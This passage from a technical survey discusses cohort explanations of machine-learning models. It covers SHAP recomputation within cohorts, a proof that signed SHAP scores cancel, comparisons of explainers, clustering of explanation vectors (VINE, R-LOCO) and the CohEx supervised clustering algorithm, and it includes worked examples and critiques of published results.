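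A feature that defines the cohort can lose its score, as BMI did in the potassium example. Rozenfeld (2024), in *On Model Extrapolation in Marginal Shapley Values*, found the same effect in a model of claims on about 680,000 French motor insurance policies. When he explained each driver's prediction using only drivers of the same age as reference data, age no longer had a score. The scores for bonus-malus, a rating that depends strongly on age, changed considerably, while those for most other features hardly changed.

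The average prediction that the scores start from also varied with age. It was close to the overall average for drivers over 27 and very different for younger ones. Two age groups could therefore have similar scores but quite different predicted claim rates. Rozenfeld moves the differences in the starting point back into the features' scores, using an assumption about which feature causes which. A simpler solution is to report each cohort's average prediction next to its scores.

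Users can easily skip recomputation by accident. According to its documentation, the SHAP software library's tree explainer has two main modes. The "interventional" mode fills in missing features from reference rows that the user supplies. The "tree_path_dependent" mode uses counts of training rows stored in the model, so an instance gets the same scores whatever cohort it belongs to. By default, the explainer uses the interventional mode only if the user supplies reference data, so supplying a cohort's members only as the rows to explain leaves their scores unchanged.

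The SHAP documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 reference rows, but small cohorts will have fewer. SHAP's Cohorts object holds explanations for groups of instances. The documented examples divide existing scores into groups, so a user who wants recomputed scores has to calculate them separately for each group.

### Mixed rows can leave the cohort

Recomputation has two limits that follow from the SHAP formula, although the CohEx paper discusses neither. One is that SHAP's mixed rows can fall outside a cohort with a slanted boundary.

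CohEx defines each cohort by a representative point and assigns every instance to the nearest one. Suppose the representatives are (0, 0) and (1, 1). The instances (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9) both belong to the cohort of (0, 0). If SHAP combines feature 1 from the first instance with feature 2 from the second, it gets (0.9, 0.9), which belongs to the other cohort.

This can produce importance where there should be none. Suppose that the model predicts 0 everywhere in the first cohort's region and 1 everywhere in the second's, and that the two instances are the first cohort's only members. We explain (0.9, 0) with both as reference data:

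- With no features known, the average prediction is 0.
- With feature 1 known, the rows are (0.9, 0) and (0.9, 0.9), so the average is 0.5.
- With feature 2 known, the rows are (0.9, 0) and (0, 0), so the average is 0.
- With both known, the prediction is 0.

Feature 1 scores 0.25 and feature 2 scores −0.25, even though the model is constant in the cohort's region. If the model predicted 10 in the other region, the scores would be 2.5 and −2.5. Recomputation reduces the leakage by excluding the other cohort's members, but it does not satisfy cohort locality.

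Boxes with sides parallel to the axes avoid the problem. A box sets a separate range for each feature, and every value in a mixed row comes from some member of the box, so the mixed row also lies in the box. The same is true of any region that sets a separate condition for each feature, such as diesel cars with drivers under 25. No other regions have this property, because if a region contains every mixture of any two members, then by repeated mixing it contains every combination of its members' feature values, and so it can be described by a separate condition for each feature.

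Nearest-representative regions usually fail this test. The boundary between two representatives is perpendicular to the line joining them, so it is parallel to the axes only if they differ in a single feature. With dozens of features, almost every boundary will be slanted. Tree-based regions are normally boxes, so they have an advantage when the explainer is SHAP. The same constraint appears in Laberge and colleagues' theory, which guarantees that their measure of interaction is zero if the model has no interactions on a rectangular domain containing the reference data. Having no interactions at the reference rows alone would not be enough.

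Even a mixed row that stays in the cohort can be unrealistic. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues show an example with reference data arranged in a ring, where ordinary SHAP evaluates the model at many points off the ring. Narrowing the neighbourhood brought the evaluated points closer to the data. To gauge how serious the boundary problem is in a particular application, a user can count the mixed rows whose nearest representative belongs to another cohort. A low count is reassuring unless the model's predictions across the boundary are extreme.

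### Signed SHAP scores cancel within a cohort

The other limit is that when a cohort serves as its own reference data, its members' signed SHAP scores average to exactly zero for every feature, whatever the model or data.

To prove it, let the cohort *X<sub>j</sub>* have *n* members, and let *m*(*S*) be the average of *v*(*S*) over all of them:

$$m(S)=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{x\in X_j}\sum_{z\in X_j} f(x_S,\,z_{\bar S})$$

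The double sum includes every pair of members in both orders, so exchanging *x* and *z* leaves it unchanged. After the exchange, *x* supplies the features outside *S* and *z* supplies those in *S*. Therefore *m*(*S*) = *m*(*S̄*), where *S̄* is the complement of *S*. The average score of feature *i* is

$$\bar\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[m(S\cup\{i\})-m(S)\bigr]$$

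Now pair each subset *S* with *T*, the set of all features other than *i* that are not in *S*. The two subsets have the same weight, because |*T*| = |*F*| − |*S*| − 1 and the two factorials in the numerator simply trade places. Since *T* ∪ {*i*} is the complement of *S*, and *T* is the complement of *S* ∪ {*i*}, we have

$$m(T\cup\{i\})-m(T)=m(S)-m(S\cup\{i\})$$

The term for *T* is therefore the negative of the term for *S*. Each term cancels with its partner's, so the sum is zero.

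In the two-member example, (0, 0.9) has scores of −0.25 and 0.25, which cancel those of (0.9, 0). Scores from the version of SHAP that uses conditional expectations also cancel across the cohort if the expectations are taken over the cohort. Every *v*(*S*) then averages to the cohort's mean prediction, so adding a feature doesn't change the average.

This is a problem for CohEx, whose cohort explanations are averages of this kind. With exact signed SHAP scores, every cohort would have the same explanation, all zeros. The generalizability loss would then be the average squared size of the scores. In the potassium example, the loss of 650 after the BMI split is the average squared potassium score. Since an instance's scores sum to the difference between its prediction and the cohort's average, minimising this loss would favour cohorts in which the predictions hardly vary, whatever rule the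 model follows there.

The CohEx paper never mentions absolute values, but its results cannot come from exact signed averages. Its bicycle rental experiment with SHAP had an importance stability loss of 0.10. Exact signed averages would be zero both before and after an instance joined a cohort, so the loss would be zero. Meng and colleagues may have used absolute values, or the scores may have come from an approximation or a mode of SHAP that does not use the cohort as reference data. Anyone who runs the released code with SHAP should check which of these it does.

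Absolute scores, the usual replacement, lose the direction of a feature's effect, as do the squared scores that Laberge and colleagues average. In the potassium example, the mean absolute potassium score is 25 in both BMI groups, so the two explanations would be identical even though potassium has opposite effects in the two groups. Herbinger and colleagues' 2023 method fits a curve to the Shapley values plotted against the feature's value. For potassium, the curve is a line that rises by 20 points per gram in the high-BMI group and falls by 20 in the low-BMI group. If a cohort explanation has to show direction, it should include such a slope or curve as well as the magnitude.

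With global reference data, signed averages still help explain why a cohort's predictions are unusually high or low, because they sum to the difference between the cohort's mean prediction and the overall mean. They do not describe how the model works inside the cohort.

### A short guide to the main explainers

The table shows what several explainers return for the switching model and the instance described above. The numbers are on different scales, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

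| Explainer | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | x₆ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, global reference data | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.20 | −0.15 | 0.10 |
| SHAP, cohort reference data | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LIME slopes, global samples, very wide kernel | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| LIME slopes, samples from the cohort only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave-one-covariate-out | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |

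**SHAP** suits users who want scores that add up to the prediction. The main choice is between the marginal version, which fills in missing features independently of the known ones, and the conditional version, which fills them in with values that are likely given the known ones. *GRANITE* (Herbinger et al.) compares the two on the model 3*x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + *x*<sub>3</sub> + 2*x*<sub>4</sub>, where feature 4 tends to follow feature 3. On its own, feature 4 has a marginal effect of 2*x*<sub>4</sub>. Its conditional effect also includes the expected value of *x*<sub>3</sub> given *x*<sub>4</sub>. The marginal version is better for finding out what the model does with a feature, and the conditional version is better for finding out what one can infer about the prediction from the feature. The two versions agree within a cohort where *x*<sub>3</sub> is constant.

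**LIME** is better than SHAP for showing direction because its slopes are rates of change and do not cancel when averaged, unlike SHAP's deviations from a mean. But LIME is sensitive to the kernel width. When Amoukou and Brunel halved the width on a data set of 1,000 German credit applicants, 20% of the coefficients changed sign. A linear fit near a boundary can also give the wrong direction. In Ghalebikesabi and colleagues' two-part model, a local linear fit gave feature 2 a positive effect when *x*<sub>1</sub> was between −0.4 and 0, where its true effect is negative. Drawing samples only from the cohort helps if the cohort's boundary matches the model's.

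**DeepLIFT**, an option for neural networks, compares the network's internal activity on an input with its activity on a reference input. It is therefore usually much faster than general-purpose SHAP, but it requires access to the network's internals. Recomputation can visibly change the explanations. Meng and colleagues trained a network on all ten handwritten digits and explained its predictions for 200 images of sevens and nines. The methods without recomputation gave noticeable importance to pixels for digits that were not in the sample, while CohEx gave those pixels less importance.

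**Gradient methods** measure how the prediction responds to a tiny change in each feature. They use no reference data, so recomputing them changes nothing and one round of clustering is enough. Plain gradients still satisfy cohort locality, because two models that agree throughout a region have the same gradients inside it. Meng and colleagues warn that explanations from a single round may lack this property, which applies to SmoothGrad but not to plain gradients, since SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the instance that may cross the boundary. Gradients are useless for decision trees, whose predictions are flat except at sudden jumps, and they assign no importance to the switch *x*<sub>6</sub>.

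**Leave-one-covariate-out importance** (LOCO) compares a model's accuracy when fitted with all the features to its accuracy when fitted without one of them. For the switching model, Amoukou and Brunel use the squared change in the prediction. Removing feature 3 doesn't change the prediction here because *x*<sub>6</sub> is still available, so LOCO gives the inactive features zero importance without any recomputation. SHAP doesn't, because it also considers subsets that lack *x*<sub>6</sub>.

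Amoukou and Brunel prove that if a cluster lies within one linear region, its average LOCO scores do not depend on the coefficients in other regions. Their proof covers only features that do not define a boundary. It therefore excludes *x*<sub>6</sub>, whose score, (*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> − *x*<sub>3</sub> − *x*<sub>4</sub>)²/4, depends on the coefficients on the inactive side. Misplaced members also make a cluster's average scores depend on the other region's coefficients, in proportion to their number. If 10% of a cluster came from the other side of the switch, the average score would be 0.03 for *x*<sub>3</sub>, compared with 0.30 for *x*<sub>1</sub>.

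LOCO needs only a fixed table of inputs and outputs, so it works when nobody can query the target model. But it requires fitting an extra model for each feature, and those models may behave differently from the target. If two features carry almost the same information, removing either one lowers accuracy only slightly, so both can score close to zero even when the target model relies heavily on them.

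## Forming cohorts by clustering explanation vectors

The simplest way to form cohorts is to group instances that have similar local explanations. It takes four steps:

1. Compute a local explanation for every instance.
2. Run an ordinary clustering algorithm on these vectors, leaving out the feature values.
3. Average the explanations within each cluster.
4. Work out which part of the input space each cluster occupies.

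An algorithm set to find two clusters in the LIME slopes for potassium puts patients A, D, E and H in one (average slope +21) and B, C, F and G in the other (−20). The first four have BMIs of 33 to 37 and the others 18 to 22, so any threshold between 22 and 33 separates the cohorts. The midpoint, 27.5, is a reasonable estimate of the model's actual boundary of 25.

The explanations stay fixed after the first step. SHAP scores computed against the whole data set therefore keep any influence from outside the cohort.

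### Putting the features on one scale

*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) introduced this procedure and called it "supervised clustering", in contrast to the unsupervised clustering of raw features. The CohEx paper uses the same name for a different technique, which groups instances by their feature values and uses the explanations only to judge the result. "Clustering in explanation space" is a clearer name for the 2018 procedure. The phrase "explanation space" comes from *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019), which applied the procedure to a model of mortality risk.

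Clustering raw features requires a decision about how to compare different units. A standard algorithm such as k-means divides the patients by BMI if the table gives potassium in grams, because BMI then varies far more than potassium, but it produces the useless split by potassium if the table uses milligrams. SHAP scores avoid this problem because they all have the units of the model's output, here percentage points of risk. They also give little weight to features that hardly affect the prediction. Slopes still depend on each feature's units, since converting potassium from grams to milligrams divides its slope by 1,000.

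In their main example, Lundberg and colleagues trained a boosted tree model on census data to predict whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year. They computed SHAP scores for 2,000 people and used hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly merges the most similar groups. People in each resulting subgroup had similar predictions for similar reasons, such as being young and single. However, as Britton (2019) pointed out in *VINE*, the researchers wrote the subgroup descriptions by hand.

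Lundberg and colleagues judged the clusters by R², the share of the variance in the model's predictions explained by the cluster averages. SHAP scores did better on this test than the Saabas method, an older heuristic for trees. Basu (2020) ran a similar test on a nearest-neighbour classifier in *On Shapley Credit Allocation for Interpretability*. SHAP reached a high R² with very few clusters, while LIME and the raw features needed many more.

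This test favours SHAP by design. An instance's scores sum to its prediction minus a constant, so instances with similar scores must have similar predictions. If *f̄<sub>j</sub>* is the average prediction in cluster *j* and there are *p* features, then

$$\bigl(f(x)-\bar f_j\bigr)^2=\Bigl(\sum_{i=1}^{p}\bigl(\phi_i(x)-e_{j,i}\bigr)\Bigr)^2\le p\,\lVert\phi(x)-e_j\rVert^2$$

Any clustering with a low generalizability loss for SHAP therefore has a high R². LIME's coefficients have no such link to the prediction.

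Members of a cluster can follow different rules even when R² is high. With all eight patients as reference data, SHAP gives each patient the same score for potassium as for BMI, so patients A and B, who both have a predicted risk of 70%, score 10 on each feature. Clustering these vectors into two groups separates the four high-risk patients (A, B, E and G) from the four low-risk ones. This split has an R² of 0.96, while the correct split by BMI has an R² of 0 because the average prediction is 50% in both groups.

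### Clustering whole curves: VINE

Britton's own method, VINE (Visual INteraction Effects), clusters curves instead of score vectors and handles one feature at a time. It computes an ICE curve for every instance, represents the curve by its slopes between successive points and groups curves with similar slopes. Two curves of the same shape therefore count as similar even if one instance has a much higher prediction. Britton first compared the heights of the curves, but this produced groups a person would recognise as wrong.

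VINE also labels each cluster automatically by training a decision tree with a single split to distinguish the cluster's members from all other instances. The split becomes the label. VINE merges two clusters if their labels use the same feature and direction and almost the same threshold. In a model of hourly bicycle rentals, the average curve for the time of day had peaks at the morning and evening rush hours. VINE found a cluster of weekends and holidays in which the peaks were much weaker.

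Britton checked the labels with the H-statistic, which measures how strongly two features interact. In three data sets, 61% to 66% of the labels used one of the three features that interacted most with the feature being plotted. Choosing features at random would have achieved 23% to 30%. The labels are therefore informative, although more than a third of them used a feature with a weaker interaction.

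The labels are easy to read, but VINE derives each one separately, so an instance can match two labels or none. When Britton tested how well the curves could reproduce the model's predictions, he averaged the curves for instances that matched two labels and used the ordinary partial dependence plot for those that matched none. VINE still reproduced the predictions better than partial dependence plots alone on all three data sets. A single split also cannot describe a cluster that needs two conditions, such as a high BMI and a high potassium intake.

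VINE also inherits the unrealistic rows of ICE curves. For the bicycle model, its output included unusually low predictions for spring days between July and December. No such days exist, but an ICE curve for the month includes them because it varies the month while keeping the season fixed. Finally, VINE produces a separate set of cohorts for each feature, so a user may have to interpret 11 groupings for the bicycle data, which has 11 features.

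### Density-based clustering of SHAP vectors

More recent work often uses HDBSCAN, which finds dense groups of points separated by sparse areas and does not require the user to choose the number of clusters. It can leave isolated points unassigned, so some instances may have no cohort.

*SHAP-Based Supervised Clustering for Sample Classification and the Generalized Waterfall Plot* (Lin and Fukuyama, 2025) applies supervised clustering to models that choose between several classes. Each instance's vector contains one SHAP score for each combination of feature and class. To avoid explaining noise that a model had memorised, Lin and Fukuyama divided the data into parts, computed the scores for each part using a model trained on the others, and averaged the scores over repeated divisions. The resulting clusters describe what a type of model tends to learn from the data, so an audit of one particular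 model would need that model's own scores instead.

Their simulation had 1,500 points with ten features, all uniform between −5 and 5. A point usually belonged to class 1 if its first two features were both positive, to class 2 if both were negative, and to class 3 if their signs differed. The raw data contained no clusters, but the SHAP vectors formed four: one for class 1, one for class 2, and two for class 3. One of the class 3 clusters corresponded to a positive first feature and a negative second one, and the other to the reverse.

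This success depended on the separate terms 4*x*<sub>1</sub> and 4*x*<sub>2</sub> in the class 1 score, which was 4*x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + 4*x*<sub>1</sub> + 4*x*<sub>2</sub> plus smaller terms. A point with *x*<sub>1</sub> = 4 and *x*<sub>2</sub> = −4 has SHAP scores of −16 and −48 for the two features, while a point with *x*<sub>1</sub> = −4 and *x*<sub>2</sub> = 4 has −48 and −16. Without the separate terms, both points would have SHAP scores of −32 and −32, and the two routes would be indistinguishable, like patients A and B.

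To display the clusters, Lin and Fukuyama adapted the waterfall plot. An ordinary waterfall plot stacks an instance's SHAP scores end to end, from the average prediction to the instance's own. With several classes, each feature contributes a vector instead of a single number, so Lin and Fukuyama join the vectors into a path and project it onto two dimensions. A clustered waterfall plot averages the vectors over each cluster and draws one path per cluster. Two paths with different shapes but nearby endpoints show that the model reached the same prediction through different feature contributions. In a model of Alzheimer's disease, two clusters of patients received the same diagnosis on the basis of different cognitive tests.

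The type of model also affects the clusters. *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (Lin and Fukuyama, 2026) compares a decision tree, a boosted tree model and a neural network. The single tree's SHAP vectors formed many small clusters that matched its leaves. On images of handwritten digits, the neural network was the most accurate model, at 98%, but only four of the ten digits formed their own clusters. The network detects strokes wherever they appear, so the same stroke can make different pixels important in different images. On the Alzheimer's data, the boosted trees' SHAP vectors formed many subgroups, while the neural network's showed a gradual progression from mild impairment to Alzheimer's.

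These differences are acceptable if the aim is to explain a particular model, but they are a problem if the clusters are supposed to represent types of patient, because models of similar accuracy (91% to 93% on the Alzheimer's data) led to different subgroups. Lin and Fukuyama also warn that UMAP, a popular method for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions, can show clusters that do not exist.

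### R-LOCO

Amoukou and Brunel's method, R-LOCO (Regional Leave Out COvariates), replaces SHAP with leave-one-covariate-out importance (LOCO). If *f*<sub>0</sub> is the model fitted with all features and *f*<sub>−j</sub> the one fitted without feature *j*, the importance of *j* for an instance *x* with outcome *y* is the increase in squared error, divided by the variance σ² of the outcomes:

$$\Delta_j(x,y)=\frac{\bigl(y-f_{-j}(x)\bigr)^2-\bigl(y-f_0(x)\bigr)^2}{\sigma^2}$$

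To explain a target model, the user takes its predictions as the outcomes. R-LOCO then clusters the vectors (Δ<sub>1</sub>, …, Δ<sub>p</sub>). By default it uses affinity propagation, which passes numerical messages between instances until some emerge as typical examples for the others, and which determines the number of clusters itself. Every member of a cluster receives the cluster's average importance as its explanation.

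R-LOCO assigns a new instance to the cluster whose members are closest to it in the input space, so it can explain the instance without computing new importance scores. On the California housing data, this step took 0.03 seconds, compared with 21 seconds for SHAP and 35 for LIME. But preparing R-LOCO took 34 seconds, so it saves time only if the user needs many explanations.

The published assignment rule compares the total distance from the new instance to all members of each cluster, which wrongly favours small clusters. Suppose one cluster has 100 members at an average distance of 1, and another has 20 members at an average distance of 4. The totals are 100 and 80, so the new instance joins the cluster that is farther away. Comparing average distances would fix this, but it would not help if the clusters overlap in the input space, because the rule uses only feature values and the clusters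 depend only on importance.

R-LOCO's main guarantee, Theorem 4.1, is the result that coefficients from other regions do not affect a cluster that lies within one linear region. It holds because changing a feature that does not define a boundary cannot move an instance out of its region, so removing the feature averages over a single linear formula. With independent features, the importance of feature *j* before division by σ² is then

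$$\Delta_j(x)=a_j^2\,\bigl(x_j-\mathbb{E}[x_j]\bigr)^2$$

where *a<sub>j</sub>* is its coefficient in that region. The theorem assumes that the clusters are correct and does not show that the algorithm will find them.

For the switching function, Amoukou and Brunel calculated the average importance vector on each side. It is (⅓, ⅓, 0, 0, 0, ⅓) when *x*<sub>6</sub> is negative and (0, 0, ⅓, ⅓, 0, ⅓) when it is positive. An instance on the negative side is always closer to the first average because its scores for features 3 and 4 are zero. Amoukou and Brunel take this as an argument for clustering by importance. But assigning instances to the nearer average in the input space would also be perfect, because the average feature values on the two sides differ only in *x*<sub>6</sub>. The two approaches differ in whether an algorithm can find the right averages. All six features have the same distribution,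 so the feature values alone give no basis for splitting on *x*<sub>6</sub>.

### Tests of R-LOCO

Amoukou and Brunel tested R-LOCO on three artificial models over 50 runs. The first was the switching function. The second also switched between two formulas, but these contained squares and square roots. The third added products of features, with two switches and therefore four combinations of active terms. For each instance, they counted how many of the *k* features in the active formula appeared among a method's top *k*, leaving out the switches. The table gives the average share, or true-positive rate:

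| Method | Switching function | Squares and roots | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-LOCO with the true clusters | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| R-LOCO | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| R-LOCO with clusters of raw inputs | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| LOCO over the whole data set | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| LIME | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| SHAP | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.44 |

Random guessing would score 0.40, 0.33 and 0.50. R-LOCO clearly works on the first two models, but on the third it is only moderately better than guessing and barely better than clustering the raw inputs. Using the true clusters gave 0.94 on the third model, so most of the loss came from the clustering.

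The third model's coefficients may explain this. The product of features 1 and 2 has a coefficient of 3√3, while the product of features 9 and 10 has a coefficient of 1. Because the coefficients are squared, feature 1 is on average 27 times as important as feature 9 when both are active. If feature 1 is active for only 4% of a cluster's members, its average importance will exceed that of feature 9, even if feature 9 is active for every member.

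The 41% reported for SHAP on the switching function is suspiciously low and close to chance. An exact SHAP score is three quarters of the feature's value if the feature is active and one quarter if it is inactive, so with uniform features the active ones should fill about 80% of the top two places. R-LOCO's 97% would still be better, but leakage alone does not explain so large a gap. The LIME figure is more plausible, because a very wide kernel gives all four features the same slope, which leads to a rate of about 50%.

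Amoukou and Brunel also compared the methods on two real data sets, Diabetes and California housing, where the right explanations are unknown. They set each method's highest-ranked features to zero and measured how much the model's error grew, then did the same with the lowest-ranked features, which should matter little. On Diabetes, R-LOCO beat every other method. Clustering SHAP scores and averaging them within clusters did no better than plain SHAP. On California, R-LOCO was best at identifying the three most important features, while the regional method of Laberge and colleagues was slightly better for the rest. R-LOCO was better at identifying unimportant features.

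The Diabetes result contrasts with the high R² that Basu found for clusters of SHAP scores. The two tests measure different things, since instances can share a prediction without depending on the same features. The masking test is biased because it measures the increase in error after removing a feature, which is close to how LOCO defines importance. Replacing a feature's value with zero can also be unrealistic. No house in California has a latitude of zero, for example, so the test may partly measure how the model handles impossible inputs.

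R-LOCO normally keeps the importance scores it used to form the clusters. Amoukou and Brunel also tried refitting the models within each cluster, which is LOCO's equivalent of recomputation, and found that this performed about as well.

### Different rules with the same explanation

R-LOCO fails on Amoukou and Brunel's example of a model in which the sign of one feature reverses the effect of another:

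$$f(x)=x_2\cdot\operatorname{sign}(x_1)$$

If both features are uniform between −1 and 1, removing either one leaves an average prediction of 0. Each feature therefore has importance *x*<sub>2</sub>² on both sides, and clustering separates large values of *x*<sub>2</sub> from small ones instead of separating the two rules. The potassium model has the same form, with BMI as the switch.

To fix this, Amoukou and Brunel add the signed differences between the full model and each reduced model to the vector. It becomes (*x*<sub>2</sub>², *x*<sub>2</sub>², *x*<sub>2</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>) when *x*<sub>1</sub> is positive and (*x*<sub>2</sub>², *x*<sub>2</sub>², −*x*<sub>2</sub>, −*x*<sub>2</sub>) when it is negative. They conclude that a clustering algorithm can then easily distinguish the two rules.

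That conclusion is wrong, because *x*<sub>2</sub> can be positive or negative. The instances (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5) follow different rules, but both have a prediction of −0.5 and the vector (0.25, 0.25, −0.5, −0.5). In general, the vector is (*f*², *f*², *f*, *f*), so it contains no information beyond the prediction. The predictions have the same distribution under both rules, so no clustering algorithm can recover the rules from these vectors. Patients A and B would also remain in the same cluster, since both have a predicted risk 20 points above average.

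Slopes do solve the problem, because the slope of *x*<sub>2</sub> is +1 on one side and −1 on the other. VINE's curves for this feature would therefore form two clean clusters, and so would LIME coefficients computed with a narrow kernel. So the choice of explanation can matter more than the choice of clustering algorithm.

### Cohorts that are hard to describe

The main objection to clustering in explanation space, which Meng and colleagues raised against VINE, is that very different instances can share a cohort. Amoukou and Brunel acknowledge that instances with similar importance need not be close in the input space. For example, patients A, B, E and G form a SHAP cluster, but they have either a high BMI and a high potassium intake or a low BMI and a low intake, so no single range of either feature describes them. With dozens of features, a cohort could consist of many such separate groups.

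The usual way to describe the clusters is to train a decision tree to predict their labels from the features and use its branches as descriptions. Amoukou and Brunel did this for the switching function. With R-LOCO's clusters, the tree split first on *x*<sub>6</sub> at zero, which is the correct boundary. With clusters of the raw inputs, it split first on *x*<sub>5</sub>, which the model never uses. However, in the published tree for R-LOCO, instances with a positive *x*<sub>6</sub> get a different label only if *x*<sub>4</sub> is at or below −0.56, so most of them share a label with the instances whose *x*<sub>6</sub> is negative. This may be a misprint, but if the tree is printed correctly, it describes the two rules poorly.

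A tree can also fit the labels perfectly and still put new instances in the wrong cohort. For the two SHAP clusters of patients, a standard tree that chooses the best split at each step splits first at a BMI of 35, then at 21.5, and finally on potassium for patients with a BMI below 21.5. It labels all eight patients correctly. But it would put a new patient with a BMI of 40 and an intake of 4.5 grams in the low-risk cohort, although the model predicts a risk of 80%. Testing the tree on instances that were not used to fit it would reveal such errors.

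If the tree proves reliable, its branches should replace the original clusters as the cohorts, and the explanations should be averaged again within each branch. Otherwise the description and the explanation may refer to different instances. Amoukou and Brunel also tested a version of R-LOCO that builds the regions with a tree from the start, choosing splits that reduce the variance of the importance scores. This guarantees a readable description, but it lowered the true-positive rate from 0.97 to 0.90 on the switching function, from 0.86 to 0.73 on the second model, and from 0.67 to 0.50 on the model with interactions.

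## Forming cohorts by supervised clustering: the CohEx procedure

Clustering explanation vectors can produce groups that are scattered across the input space. CohEx avoids this by forming groups from feature values and judging them by their explanations. This approach comes from a clustering method for data with class labels.

### Supervised clustering with class labels

Eick, Zeidat and Zhao (2005), in *Supervised Clustering*, assume that every instance already has a class label, such as the species of a flower. An ordinary clustering algorithm ignores such labels and looks for tight groups. Supervised clustering looks for groups whose members mostly share a class. A solution is a set of representatives, which are themselves rows of the data, and every instance joins its nearest representative. The labels affect only the score of the result, where lower is better:

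$$q=\frac{m}{n}+\beta\sqrt{\frac{\max(k-c,\,0)}{n}}$$

The first term is the impurity, *m*/*n*, where *m* is the number of instances that do not belong to the most common class in their cluster and *n* is the total number of instances. The second term penalises a solution with more clusters (*k*) than classes (*c*), and β sets the weight of the penalty. Zeidat, Eick and Zhao explain in a follow-up report, *Supervised Clustering* (2006), that the penalty is not linear because one more cluster changes a solution much more when there are few clusters than when there are many.

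A data set of 150 rows has 2<sup>150</sup> possible sets of representatives, so nobody can score them all. Eick and colleagues therefore use a greedy search called SRIDHCR (Single Representative Insertion/Deletion Steepest Decent Hill Climbing with Randomized Restart):

1. Choose between *c* + 1 and 2*c* representatives at random.
2. Score every solution that differs by one added or one removed representative.
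3. Move to the best of these if it improves the score, and return to step 2. A tie counts as an improvement only if the new solution has more representatives.
4. Otherwise stop. Repeat the whole search from new random starts and keep the best result.

Eick and colleagues illustrate the search with the Iris data, which contain 150 flowers of three species. The run starts with flowers 5, 30, 48, 72 and 150 as representatives. Step 2 then compares 150 alternatives, 145 with one more representative and 5 with one fewer. They do not give the value of β for this run, but β = 0.1 reproduces the published scores:

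| Step | Change | Representatives | Minority flowers | Impurity | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Random start | 5 | 13 | 0.087 | 0.012 | 0.098 |
| 1 | Add 110 | 6 | 6 | 0.040 | 0.014 | 0.054 |
| 2 | Add 52 | 7 | 4 | 0.027 | 0.016 | 0.043 |
| 3 | Add 86 | 8 | 3 | 0.020 | 0.018 | 0.038 |
| 4 | Add 73 | 9 | 2 | 0.013 | 0.020 | 0.033 |
| 5 | Remove one | 8 | 2 | 0.013 | 0.018 | 0.032 |
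| 6 | Remove one | 7 | 2 | 0.013 | 0.016 | 0.030 |
| 7 | Remove 72 | 6 | 2 | 0.013 | 0.014 | 0.027 |

The only discrepancy is at step 5, where the published score is 0.031. The exact value is 0.0316, so they probably truncated it.

The search first adds representatives to reduce the impurity and then removes those that are no longer needed. At the start, removing flower 72 would have raised the score to 0.341 because two species would have shared a cluster. By step 7, flowers 52, 73 and 86 had made flower 72 redundant.

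With the same β, another algorithm beat the final score of 0.027. It found five representatives with only one minority flower, which gives a score of 0.018. Over 50 random starts, SRIDHCR's scores ranged from 0.018 to 0.045 and averaged 0.029, so this run was ordinary.

### Replacing class labels with explanations

CohEx keeps the nearest-representative rule but replaces the class label with the instance's local explanation. Explanations are vectors of numbers, so there is no majority class to count. Meng and colleagues use the generalizability loss instead of the impurity, and an expected number of cohorts, *k*\*, instead of the number of classes:

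$$\min_{k,\,c_1,\dots,c_k}\;\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sum_{x\in X_j}\lVert \omega(x\mid X_j)-e_j\rVert^2+\lambda\sqrt{\max\Bigl(\frac{k-k^*}{|X|},\,0\Bigr)}$$

Here *c<sub>j</sub>* is the representative of cohort *X<sub>j</sub>*, and *e<sub>j</sub>* is the average of its members' explanations. The explainer computes each of these explanations using only the cohort's members as reference data.

The penalty is zero for up to *k*\* cohorts. Beyond that, the first extra cohort increases the penalty the most. With 1,000 instances, it adds 0.032λ to the objective, and the second adds another 0.013λ. In the experiments, CohEx always ended with exactly *k*\* cohorts.

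A suitable λ depends on the units of the explanations. Impurity is always between 0 and 1, so a β of 0.1 has a similar meaning for any data set. The generalizability loss has no fixed scale. Expressing slopes in percentage points instead of fractions multiplies the loss by 10,000, so λ must grow by the same factor to have the same effect.

Meng and colleagues note that the objective includes global and local explanations as extreme cases. If *k*\* is 1 and λ is large enough, the best solution is a single cohort, which gives a global explanation. If *k*\* equals the number of instances, the penalty disappears and each instance can have its own cohort. They call this equivalent to local explanation, but this isn't true for SHAP, because its scores are all zero when recomputed within a cohort of one.

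Nearest-representative regions are also convex under straight-line distance, so CohEx has to cover a ring-shaped or crescent-shaped region with several cohorts. In one of Zeidat and colleagues' artificial data sets, SRIDHCR needed five clusters for a single large oval class. Neighbouring cohorts with almost identical explanations may therefore be parts of one region, and a user can report them together.

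A new instance can also be assigned to the cohort of its nearest representative and receive that cohort's explanation without another run of the explainer. Eick and colleagues tested the equivalent idea for class labels, giving each new instance the class of its nearest representative. On a set of heart disease records, this method was 83% accurate with two representatives, compared with 77% for a nearest-neighbour classifier that used all the training data. In Zeidat and colleagues' tests on vowel sounds, however, using representatives lowered accuracy from 98% to 78%. A user can check how well this works for explanations by computing them for some held-out instances and comparing them with those of the assigned cohorts.

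### The algorithm

CohEx alternates between recomputing explanations and changing the cohorts:

1. Choose *k*\* instances at random as representatives.
2. Assign every instance to its nearest representative.
3. Recompute the local explanation of every instance, using only its cohort as reference data.
4. Average the explanations in each cohort.
5. Keep the new explanations fixed and run a supervised clustering algorithm on them. This gives new cohorts, possibly a different number of them.
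6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the clustering loss has not decreased for a set number of rounds.
7. Start again from step 1 a set number of times and return the result with the lowest loss.

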